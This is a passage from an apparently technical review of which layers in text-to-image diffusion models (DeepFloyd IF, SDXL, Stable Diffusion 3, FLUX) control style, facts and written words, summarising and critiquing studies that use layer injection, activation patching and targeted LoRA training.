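| The President of the United States | Joe Biden | 12 | 12–14: upward path, last three of four at 8 × 8 | 13–15: upward path, last two at 8 × 8 and first at 16 × 16 |
| Van Gogh's style | a painting | 12 | 12–14, as above | 13–15, as above |
| Monet's style | a painting | 16 | 16–18: upward path, last three of four at 16 × 16 | 17–19: upward path, last two at 16 × 16 and first at 32 × 32 |

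The window starts reported for DeepFloyd IF could also be matrix numbers rather than layer numbers. The appendix numbers the model's 44 text key and value matrices from 0, and the reported starts are all even, so each could refer to a key matrix. The windows would then start at layers 4, 7 and 9. The first would cover all three downward layers at 16 × 16, and the second all three at 8 × 8. I think this is less likely, because the results for the other models are given in layer numbers, but the DeepFloyd results alone do not rule it out.

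Basu and colleagues conclude that the location of the controlling layers depends on the prompt, not on the attribute. One fact and one style share a window of layers, while the windows for the two facts start six layers apart and those for the two styles start four layers apart.

This is a broad conclusion to draw from four displayed examples. None of them concerns an object, and the human raters saw no pictures from DeepFloyd IF. The gaps could also be due to chance. A three-layer window has 20 possible starting positions in this model, and two starts chosen at random would be between six and seven layers apart on average. Repeating the search with new starting noise would test this. If the search returned layer 6 for "The British Monarch" each time, the difference between the prompts would be real.

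If the difference in starting layers is real, it may depend on how much of the picture has to change. If DeepFloyd IF draws Elizabeth II for "The British Monarch", as the other models do, turning her into Prince Charles changes the hair, the clothes and the figure's outline. Turning one president into another may only require a new face, which later layers could produce. Van Gogh's long swirls also cover more of a picture than Monet's short dabs, and Van Gogh's window lies at a coarser resolution if the layers are numbered from 1. This explanation is a guess to fit four cases, and SDXL is a counterexample, since both facts start at the same layer there.

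At least one attribute seems to have a fixed location in DeepFloyd IF. Staniszewski and colleagues found that layer 17 alone controls written words across a set of prompts.

### Would the other models vary in the same way?

For the other models, LocoGen averages the scores of all prompts before it chooses a window, which can hide differences between them. In this invented example, a lower score means that more of the style has gone:

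| Window starts at | Van Gogh prompt | Monet prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.235 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.220 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.235 |

Averaging gives layer 14, which is not the best starting layer for either prompt. Scoring the same pictures separately for each prompt would give layers 12 and 16, as in DeepFloyd IF. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from how the researchers summarised the results.

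This probably doesn't account for everything, judging by the sample pictures from Basu and colleagues. Their appendix shows results for six individual prompts each in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OpenJourney, and eight in SDXL. They report that the attribute's usual starting layer works in all 26 cases. In SDXL, for example, layer 45 works for both the Van Gogh and Monet prompts.

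However, a shared window that works may not be the best one for each prompt. In the example above, layer 14 would lower both scores. The paper does not report whether the Van Gogh window in DeepFloyd IF also weakens Monet's style. If it does, DeepFloyd IF may also have a shared window for style.

Zarei and colleagues studied a much larger sample, the styles of 1,108 artists, in PixArt-α, which also uses a T5 encoder. The number of blocks that had to receive a neutral prompt varied widely between artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight of the 28 blocks, and both his style and Patrick Caulfield's took fewer than Van Gogh's. Certain blocks still ranked repeatedly among the most important, so artists can evidently differ in the layers they depend on while having some in common.

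The same study gives some evidence that the text encoder is linked to how widely knowledge is spread across blocks. Knowledge was spread over many blocks in PixArt-α, which uses T5, and concentrated in a few in SANA, whose encoder attends only to earlier tokens. But FLUX also uses T5, and its knowledge of copyrighted characters was highly concentrated. The three models also differ in architecture and training, so the encoder is not the only possible explanation.

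A fair comparison would require finding the best window for each prompt in every model, using several starting noises. If the window moves much more between two artists than between two noises for the same artist, the window's location depends on the prompt in that model.

### Which tokens can carry Van Gogh

LocoEdit changes how a layer responds to the last token of the subject. In DeepFloyd IF, this did not produce semantically correct pictures for style, objects or facts. The paper's explanation is that T5 lets every token attend to every other, so tokens outside the edit also carry information about the artist. This is presented as settled in the main text but as a hypothesis in the appendix.

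The prompt "a house in the style of van gogh" illustrates the difference. Treating each word as one token, the table shows which vectors could contain information about the artist:

| Token | CLIP, attention to earlier tokens only | T5, attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| a, house, in, the, style, of | no | yes |
| van | only "van", without "gogh" | yes |
| gogh | yes | yes |
| end marker and padding | yes | yes |

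Basu and colleagues emphasise tokens "beyond the last subject token". In this prompt, only the end marker and the padding follow "gogh", and they can carry the artist's name in both CLIP and T5. In T5, earlier words such as "house" can carry it too.

As evidence, they show an attention map of this prompt from the last layer of T5, with substantial weights between words in both directions. The map has twelve heads, while the T5-XXL encoder in DeepFloyd IF has 64 per layer, so the map probably comes from a smaller T5. This hardly affects the argument, because all T5 encoders attend in both directions. The bigger limitation is that an attention weight shows where a token takes information from, but not whether the resulting vector can make a picture look like a Van Gogh.

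### Why the pictures become meaningless

The hypothesis explains why an edit might have too little effect. If the words "house" and "style" still carry information about Van Gogh after the edit, the model should keep painting houses in his style. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes a similar failure in Flux, where older removal methods leave part of the concept behind. It also names T5 and Flux's lack of separate cross-attention layers as major obstacles.

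The edit failed differently in DeepFloyd IF, where the pictures lost their content. This suggests that the edit damaged the layers rather than only missing some of the tokens that carry the style.

One possible cause is that the edit spread to other words, since LocoEdit also affects tokens whose vectors resemble the edited token's. If the T5 vectors for all the words in a prompt share a large component, changing the response to "gogh" would also change the response to "house".

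The joined keys may also cause the damage. In DeepFloyd IF, an edited text key that matches too many image positions would draw attention away from the image keys, so the positions could no longer share information with one another. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers have only text keys, so this cannot happen there. An experimenter could test this explanation by editing only the value matrices in DeepFloyd IF, which would leave each edited layer's own keys intact. If the pictures then came out sensible, that would suggest that editing the keys caused the damage.

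One could test the T5 hypothesis without changing any weights by replacing only the vector for "gogh" with the vector for "painting" in the three located layers and keeping the rest of the original prompt. The same test in Stable Diffusion 1.5 would provide a comparison. If Van Gogh's style survived in DeepFloyd IF but faded in Stable Diffusion, that would be good evidence that replacing a single token's vector is not enough to remove a style with T5.

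### Where T5 holds a concept

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues ran a related experiment on FLUX in *Follow the Flow* (2025). They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of selected tokens, and replaced all the others with vectors from an empty, padded prompt. FLUX then generated an image from these vectors, and a vision-language model judged whether the object or other concept appeared in it.

The data covered 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from 1,053 prompts. For 89 percent of these items, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the whole concept, and usually only one or two of the item's tokens could do so. For example, "Gate" was sufficient for "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", and "lic" was sufficient for "pelican", which T5 splits into "pe", "lic" and "an".

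The remaining tokens of an item were largely redundant. When Kaplan and colleagues removed them from prompts that FLUX had drawn correctly, about 99 percent of the pictures stayed correct. Across all the prompts they tested this way, the failure rate fell from 16.5 to 13 percent.

Information passed between different items in the same prompt, such as "tree" and "lake", in 11 percent of 15,950 pairs. It went from earlier items to later ones about as often as the reverse, as one would expect from attention in both directions. In the other 89 percent, an item's tokens did not visibly contain the other item; in "a green dog", for instance, the token "dog" carried no green.

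These results suggest a different reason why LocoEdit might fail. T5 may concentrate a name in one token, as CLIP-based editing assumes, but not always in the last one. Kaplan and colleagues found that the informative token in T5 can appear anywhere within an item. If "van" carried the information about the artist in DeepFloyd IF, LocoEdit would have changed the response to the wrong token. If the researchers restored only the last subject token, a similar mismatch could also help explain why they found no single causal state in the T5 encoder.

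In SDXL Turbo's CLIP text encoders, Kaplan and colleagues also found most of the prompt's meaning in one summarising token, while the tokens of individual items were weak. A subject's last token is therefore less dominant in CLIP than the explanation for LocoEdit's success requires. The edit may work with CLIP partly because it also affects the summarising token.

FLUX and DeepFloyd IF both use T5-XXL, so their text encoders are comparable even though different networks process the vectors. The bigger difference is that Kaplan and colleagues mostly tested things that occupy part of a picture, whereas a painter's style affects all of it and may spread to more words. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which they cite, found that T5 can combine information from several words into a single token when a prompt describes where objects are.

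### Changes that work with T5

Kaplan and colleagues also changed what FLUX draws by replacing the vectors of a single item. They used 110 prompts in which the context misleads the model. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX drew a zebra crossing. When they encoded "standing zebra" separately and put its vectors into the full prompt, FLUX drew the animal. Across the prompts, this reduced misinterpretations from 94 to 14 percent in one version of FLUX and from 79 to 20 percent in another.

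The other words kept their vectors from the misleading context. If those words had carried enough of the wrong meaning to determine the picture, the replacement would have failed. So changing one item can be enough with T5, at least for objects. However, the method replaces all of the item's tokens, and it alters one prompt at a time without editing the model's weights.

Permanent changes are also possible. Fine-tuning five blocks of PixArt-α, which reads its prompts through T5, removed painters' styles from the model. Fine-tuning trains the weights on pictures, so it does not depend on choosing the right token in advance.

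The obvious next step for a closed-form edit of DeepFloyd IF is to target the token that carries the concept instead of always choosing the last one. Finding that token may not require generating a picture for every token. Kaplan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise redundant tokens from their T5 vectors alone, with 83 percent accuracy. If an edit aimed at the informative token still produced meaningless pictures, the joined text and image keys would be a more likely cause than the choice of token.

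## Words written inside images, from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3

A prompt can specify a word to appear in the image, such as "STOP" on a sign. Staniszewski and colleagues found that the word is determined by three of the 70 cross-attention layers in SDXL, one of the 22 in DeepFloyd IF, and one of the 24 joint attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3. The DeepFloyd result is surprising because the windows of layers that LocoGen found to control style and facts in that model varied with the prompt.

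### Why Stable Diffusion 3 needs a different test

Staniszewski and colleagues used prompt injection on one layer at a time in SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. This method does not work in Stable Diffusion 3, where the text vectors change from layer to layer.

In joint attention, the text vectors and image patches form one sequence, and every position can attend to all the others. *ConceptAttention* (2025) explains that text and image have separate query, key and value matrices, and that each layer adds its result to both sets of vectors. The text vectors that reach layer 10 have therefore passed through nine layers. Vectors taken straight from the text encoder would be a kind of input that layer 10 never received in training.

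The solution is to replace the layer's keys and values instead of its prompt, a form of activation patching:

1. The model generates a picture from the target prompt, and the experimenters store the text keys and values.
2. The model generates a picture from the source prompt. In layer $l$, the stored text keys and values replace the layer's own, while those computed from the image stay as they are.

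With $\tilde K_l$ and $\tilde V_l$ for the stored text part and $h_l$ for the image features, the patched layer uses

$$K_l = \bigl[\tilde K_l;\ h_lW^K_{\text{image}}\bigr], \qquad V_l = \bigl[\tilde V_l;\ h_lW^V_{\text{image}}\bigr].$$

In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, where every layer receives the same text vectors, patching and injection amount to the same thing.

In Stable Diffusion 3, patching may carry over information about the target picture as well as the prompt, because the stored text vectors have already attended to that picture. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) gives an example from FLUX.2 Klein, a model that can edit a reference image. After the model's eighth block, the text vectors contained enough information about the reference to reproduce a parking garage that was not in the written instruction.

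In Stable Diffusion 3, a patch to layer 10 can also affect later layers, because the text positions in layer 10 attend to the replaced values and carry the result into layers 11 to 24. In a U-Net, all the other cross-attention layers still receive the original prompt, so "one layer" describes the patch more accurately in the two older models.

### Prompts and scores

The prompts come from two benchmarks, each with 400 prompts. SimpleBench uses one sentence, 'A sign that says "…"', and changes only the quoted word. CreativeBench has more varied scenes, such as a garden of flowers with a word written in it. Staniszewski and colleagues used 100 prompts from each benchmark to find the layers and the other 300 for testing. The target prompt is the same as the source prompt except for the word to be written.

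An optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the word in the picture. The researchers chose one that does not interpret the scene, because programs that do tend to guess words that are not there. They then compute an F1 score from the letters:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Precision is the share of the letters the program read that occur in the requested word, and recall is the share of the requested word's letters that the program read. If the requested word is "spring" and the picture contains "sprig", precision is 1, recall is 5/6 and the score is 0.91. Unrelated words can also score above zero. For example, "summer" and "spring" share two of their six letters, so the score is 0.33.

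The search tests each layer on its own and averages its scores over all the prompts. It keeps the layer with the best average and any others whose average is within a set margin of it.

| Model | Attention layers | Layers that control the word | Key and value parameters in them | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70 | 55, 56, 57 | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 17 | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
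| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 10 | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

These small shares cover only the matrices that take in the prompt. Drawing legible letters also requires the rest of the network, so the figures do not mean that less than one percent of the model produces the text.

### Layers 55 to 57 in SDXL

The parameter count helps to place the three SDXL layers. Each token vector in SDXL has 2,048 numbers, and the layers at 32 × 32 turn it into keys and values of 1,280 numbers. Three layers with two matrices each have

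$$3 \times 2 \times 2048 \times 1280 = 15{,}728{,}640$$

parameters, the 15.7 million in the table. The layers at 64 × 64 are half as wide, and three of them would have only 7.9 million. This rules out a numbering that puts the middle block last, as some software does, because layers 55 to 57 would then be at 64 × 64.

Another experiment shows that Staniszewski and colleagues number the layers from 0. They injected the target prompt into larger and larger groups of layers, including 54–63, 34–63 and 0–69. Counted from 0 in the order the layers run, these groups are the stack up.0.2, all three stacks of `up_blocks.0` and the whole network. Layers 55 to 57 are therefore the second, third and fourth layers of up.0.2, not its first three. This stack comes directly after up.0.1, where LocoGen located style.

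The same experiment measured how the word and the rest of the picture changed. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, and identical pictures score 1.

| Layers with the target prompt | F1 for the new word | F1 for the old word | SSIM with the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
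| 55–57 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 54–63 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 34–63 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| all 70 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

SDXL spells badly, so even injecting into every layer raises the score for the new word only from 0.19 to 0.34. Three layers are enough for 0.13 of that 0.15 gain. Injecting into layer 55 alone weakens the old word but hardly produces the new one, and adding layer 56 brings most of the gain. Without a score for layer 56 alone, it is unclear whether that layer would be enough by itself or works only together with layer 55.

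The other 67 layers contribute almost nothing to the written word but change the picture around it considerably, even though the two prompts differ only in that word. The word's meaning evidently affects the scene through these layers. Staniszewski and colleagues show this with faces in Stable Diffusion 3. They generated a young man holding a sign with an insult on it, then replaced the insult with something milder. The man looked less angry and more neutral when the whole model received the milder prompt, but his expression did not become more neutral when only layer 10 received it.

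### Does the layer read only the word?

A layer that changes the word might also take up the rest of the target prompt. To check, Staniszewski and colleagues split their prompts into a scene, such as a book cover or a road sign, and a word. They changed the word alone in the located layers, then the word and the scene together, while all the other layers kept the original prompt. CLIP measured the fit to each scene. The results for DeepFloyd IF are:

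| Prompt in layer 17 | Fit to the old scene | Fit to the new scene | F1 for the old word | F1 for the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old scene, old word | 0.721 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.244 |
| old scene, new word | 0.729 | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
| new scene, new word | 0.721 | 0.465 | 0.275 | 0.452 |

Changing the word nearly doubles its score. Changing the scene as well raises the fit to the new scene by only 0.012, although the gap between the old scene's score and the new one's is 0.268. Layer 17 therefore mainly affects the word and has little effect on the scene. The test does not cover other attributes that the layer might affect, such as a painter's style.

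The old and new words come from the same pool, so after a complete replacement the new word should score about as high as the old word did originally. By that standard, the located layers produce about 75 percent of the possible gain in DeepFloyd IF and 80 percent in SDXL, but only 33 percent in Stable Diffusion 3, where the new word's score rises from 0.231 to 0.333 and the old word originally scored 0.544.

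Patching layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 works better for removing a word than for replacing it with another. On SimpleBench, patching this layer gave an F1 score of 0.68. An adapted version of Prompt-to-Prompt, an older editing method, reached 0.90 with the same model, though it changed the rest of the picture more (SSIM of 0.58 against 0.74). The model can write the new word more accurately than it does when only layer 10 is patched, so other layers must contribute to the spelling.

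The start of denoising also seems to matter more in Stable Diffusion 3 than in SDXL. Leaving the first two of Stable Diffusion 3's 28 steps unpatched lowered the SimpleBench score from 0.68 to 0.53. In SDXL, leaving the first four of 50 steps unpatched made no difference to the word in the image.

### Training three layers instead of all

Staniszewski and colleagues then tried to improve SDXL's spelling by training LoRA adapters on 74,285 images that contain text. They applied the adapters to only layers 55 to 57 in one version and to all 70 cross-attention layers in the other.

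The full version learned faster at first, but after 20 epochs, or passes through the data, its pictures had lost much of their variety and the model began to collapse. The three-layer version kept improving and ended with better spelling and little change in variety. Even with 200,000 training pictures, the full version spelled worse than the three-layer version did with 20,000.

Part of this difference may come from the training settings. In the comparison of data sizes, both versions trained for 12,000 steps at the same learning rate, which may be too high for the version that changes 23 times as many layers at once.

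A further test avoids this problem by keeping the number of layers the same. The researchers trained other sets of three adjacent layers, chosen for particularly high or low scores in the search. None worked nearly as well as layers 55 to 57, and some made SDXL's spelling worse. This control, which LocoEdit lacks, is good evidence that location matters for this kind of training.

When the researchers repeated the word replacement with the fine-tuned SDXL, the F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on SimpleBench but only from 0.32 to 0.33 on CreativeBench. All the training captions followed the pattern 'An image with text saying "…"', which is much closer to SimpleBench's prompts than to CreativeBench's.

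The located layers can also keep offensive words out of pictures. In SDXL, replacing the word in only the three layers worked almost as well as replacing it everywhere, with F1 scores for the offensive word of 0.20 and 0.19 respectively. It also preserved more of the picture (SSIM of 0.79 against 0.66). For both methods, the published word and toxicity scores for DeepFloyd IF are identical to those for Stable Diffusion 3, so one model's scores may have been copied by mistake.

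### One DeepFloyd layer for many words

Averaging may explain part of the contrast with LocoGen's shifting windows, since the word search averages over 200 prompt pairs, while Basu and colleagues reported a separate window for each DeepFloyd prompt. But it can't explain all of the contrast, because layer 17 achieves three quarters of the possible gain, which would hardly be possible if many of the words depended mainly on other layers.

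Written words also vary in fewer ways than faces or brushwork. To write "spring" instead of "summer", the model copies different letters from the prompt onto the same surface, and one layer could pass on the letters of any word. There is less reason to expect one layer to handle every face or painting style.

An experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 supports this explanation. Staniszewski and colleagues tried to change the style of the lettering between handwritten, neon, graffiti and comic while keeping the words the same. No single layer, including layer 10, controlled the style. They had to patch at least seven of the 24 layers to change it, which also changed the background considerably. In this model, the choice of word therefore depends on far fewer layers than the style of its letters does.

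That experiment used CLIP to judge the lettering, so both the measure and the attribute changed. OCR gives a clear signal because the score rises only if the right letters appear. In DeepFloyd IF, the average score for the new word goes from 0.24 to 0.48. CLIP-Score is noisier, so with a single prompt the best window could shift even if the controlling layers stayed the same.

Searching for a single layer gives a clear answer only when one layer has most of the control, so the search's success is evidence that control over words is concentrated. The search would miss a style that needs two layers together, which LocoGen's three-layer windows could find. Those windows give a slightly less precise location, since a window that contains layer 17 can start at layer 15, 16 or 17. This could explain a shift of up to two layers between prompts, but not the gaps of four and six layers that LocoGen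 found.

If LocoGen's DeepFloyd numbers refer to layers, its window for Monet includes the layer that controls words, whether either study counts from 0 or from 1. Either this layer also responds to a painter's name, or changing one of the other two layers in the window removes Monet's style. Injecting "a painting" into layer 17 alone would show which. For now, the two results are compatible, because DeepFloyd IF can use a fixed layer for written words even if the layers that control styles and facts vary with the prompt.

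### Objects, colours and styles in later transformers

Researchers have since applied similar tests to FLUX, which has 19 blocks with separate text and image streams followed by 38 blocks with a single joined stream. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two prompts and fed the text vectors of the second into chosen blocks of a third run, using 100 pictures per test. Feeding them into blocks 20–29 changed the object in every picture and the colour in none. Feeding them into blocks 30–57 changed the colour in 95 percent of pictures and the object in none, while feeding them into blocks 1–19 changed neither. Yang and colleagues call the later blocks the style blocks, but their prompts varied only colour, as in the B-LoRA experiment on SDXL. For painters' styles, the best evidence is still the work of Zarei and colleagues on PixArt-α.

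The result for blocks 1–19 seems to conflict with *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds attributes such as curly hair, a facial expression or a season to the picture. When the researchers set the block's contribution to all 4,096 image patches to zero, the later blocks did not restore the attribute. But the two experiments test different things. In *SplitFlux*, blocks 20–57 still received the first prompt and could override the change, whereas zeroing tests whether block 18's contribution is necessary. Zeroing also removes whatever else the block contributes, so the attribute may have disappeared because the later blocks received unusual image features. Replacing the block's contribution with one from a prompt for straight hair would be a more specific test.
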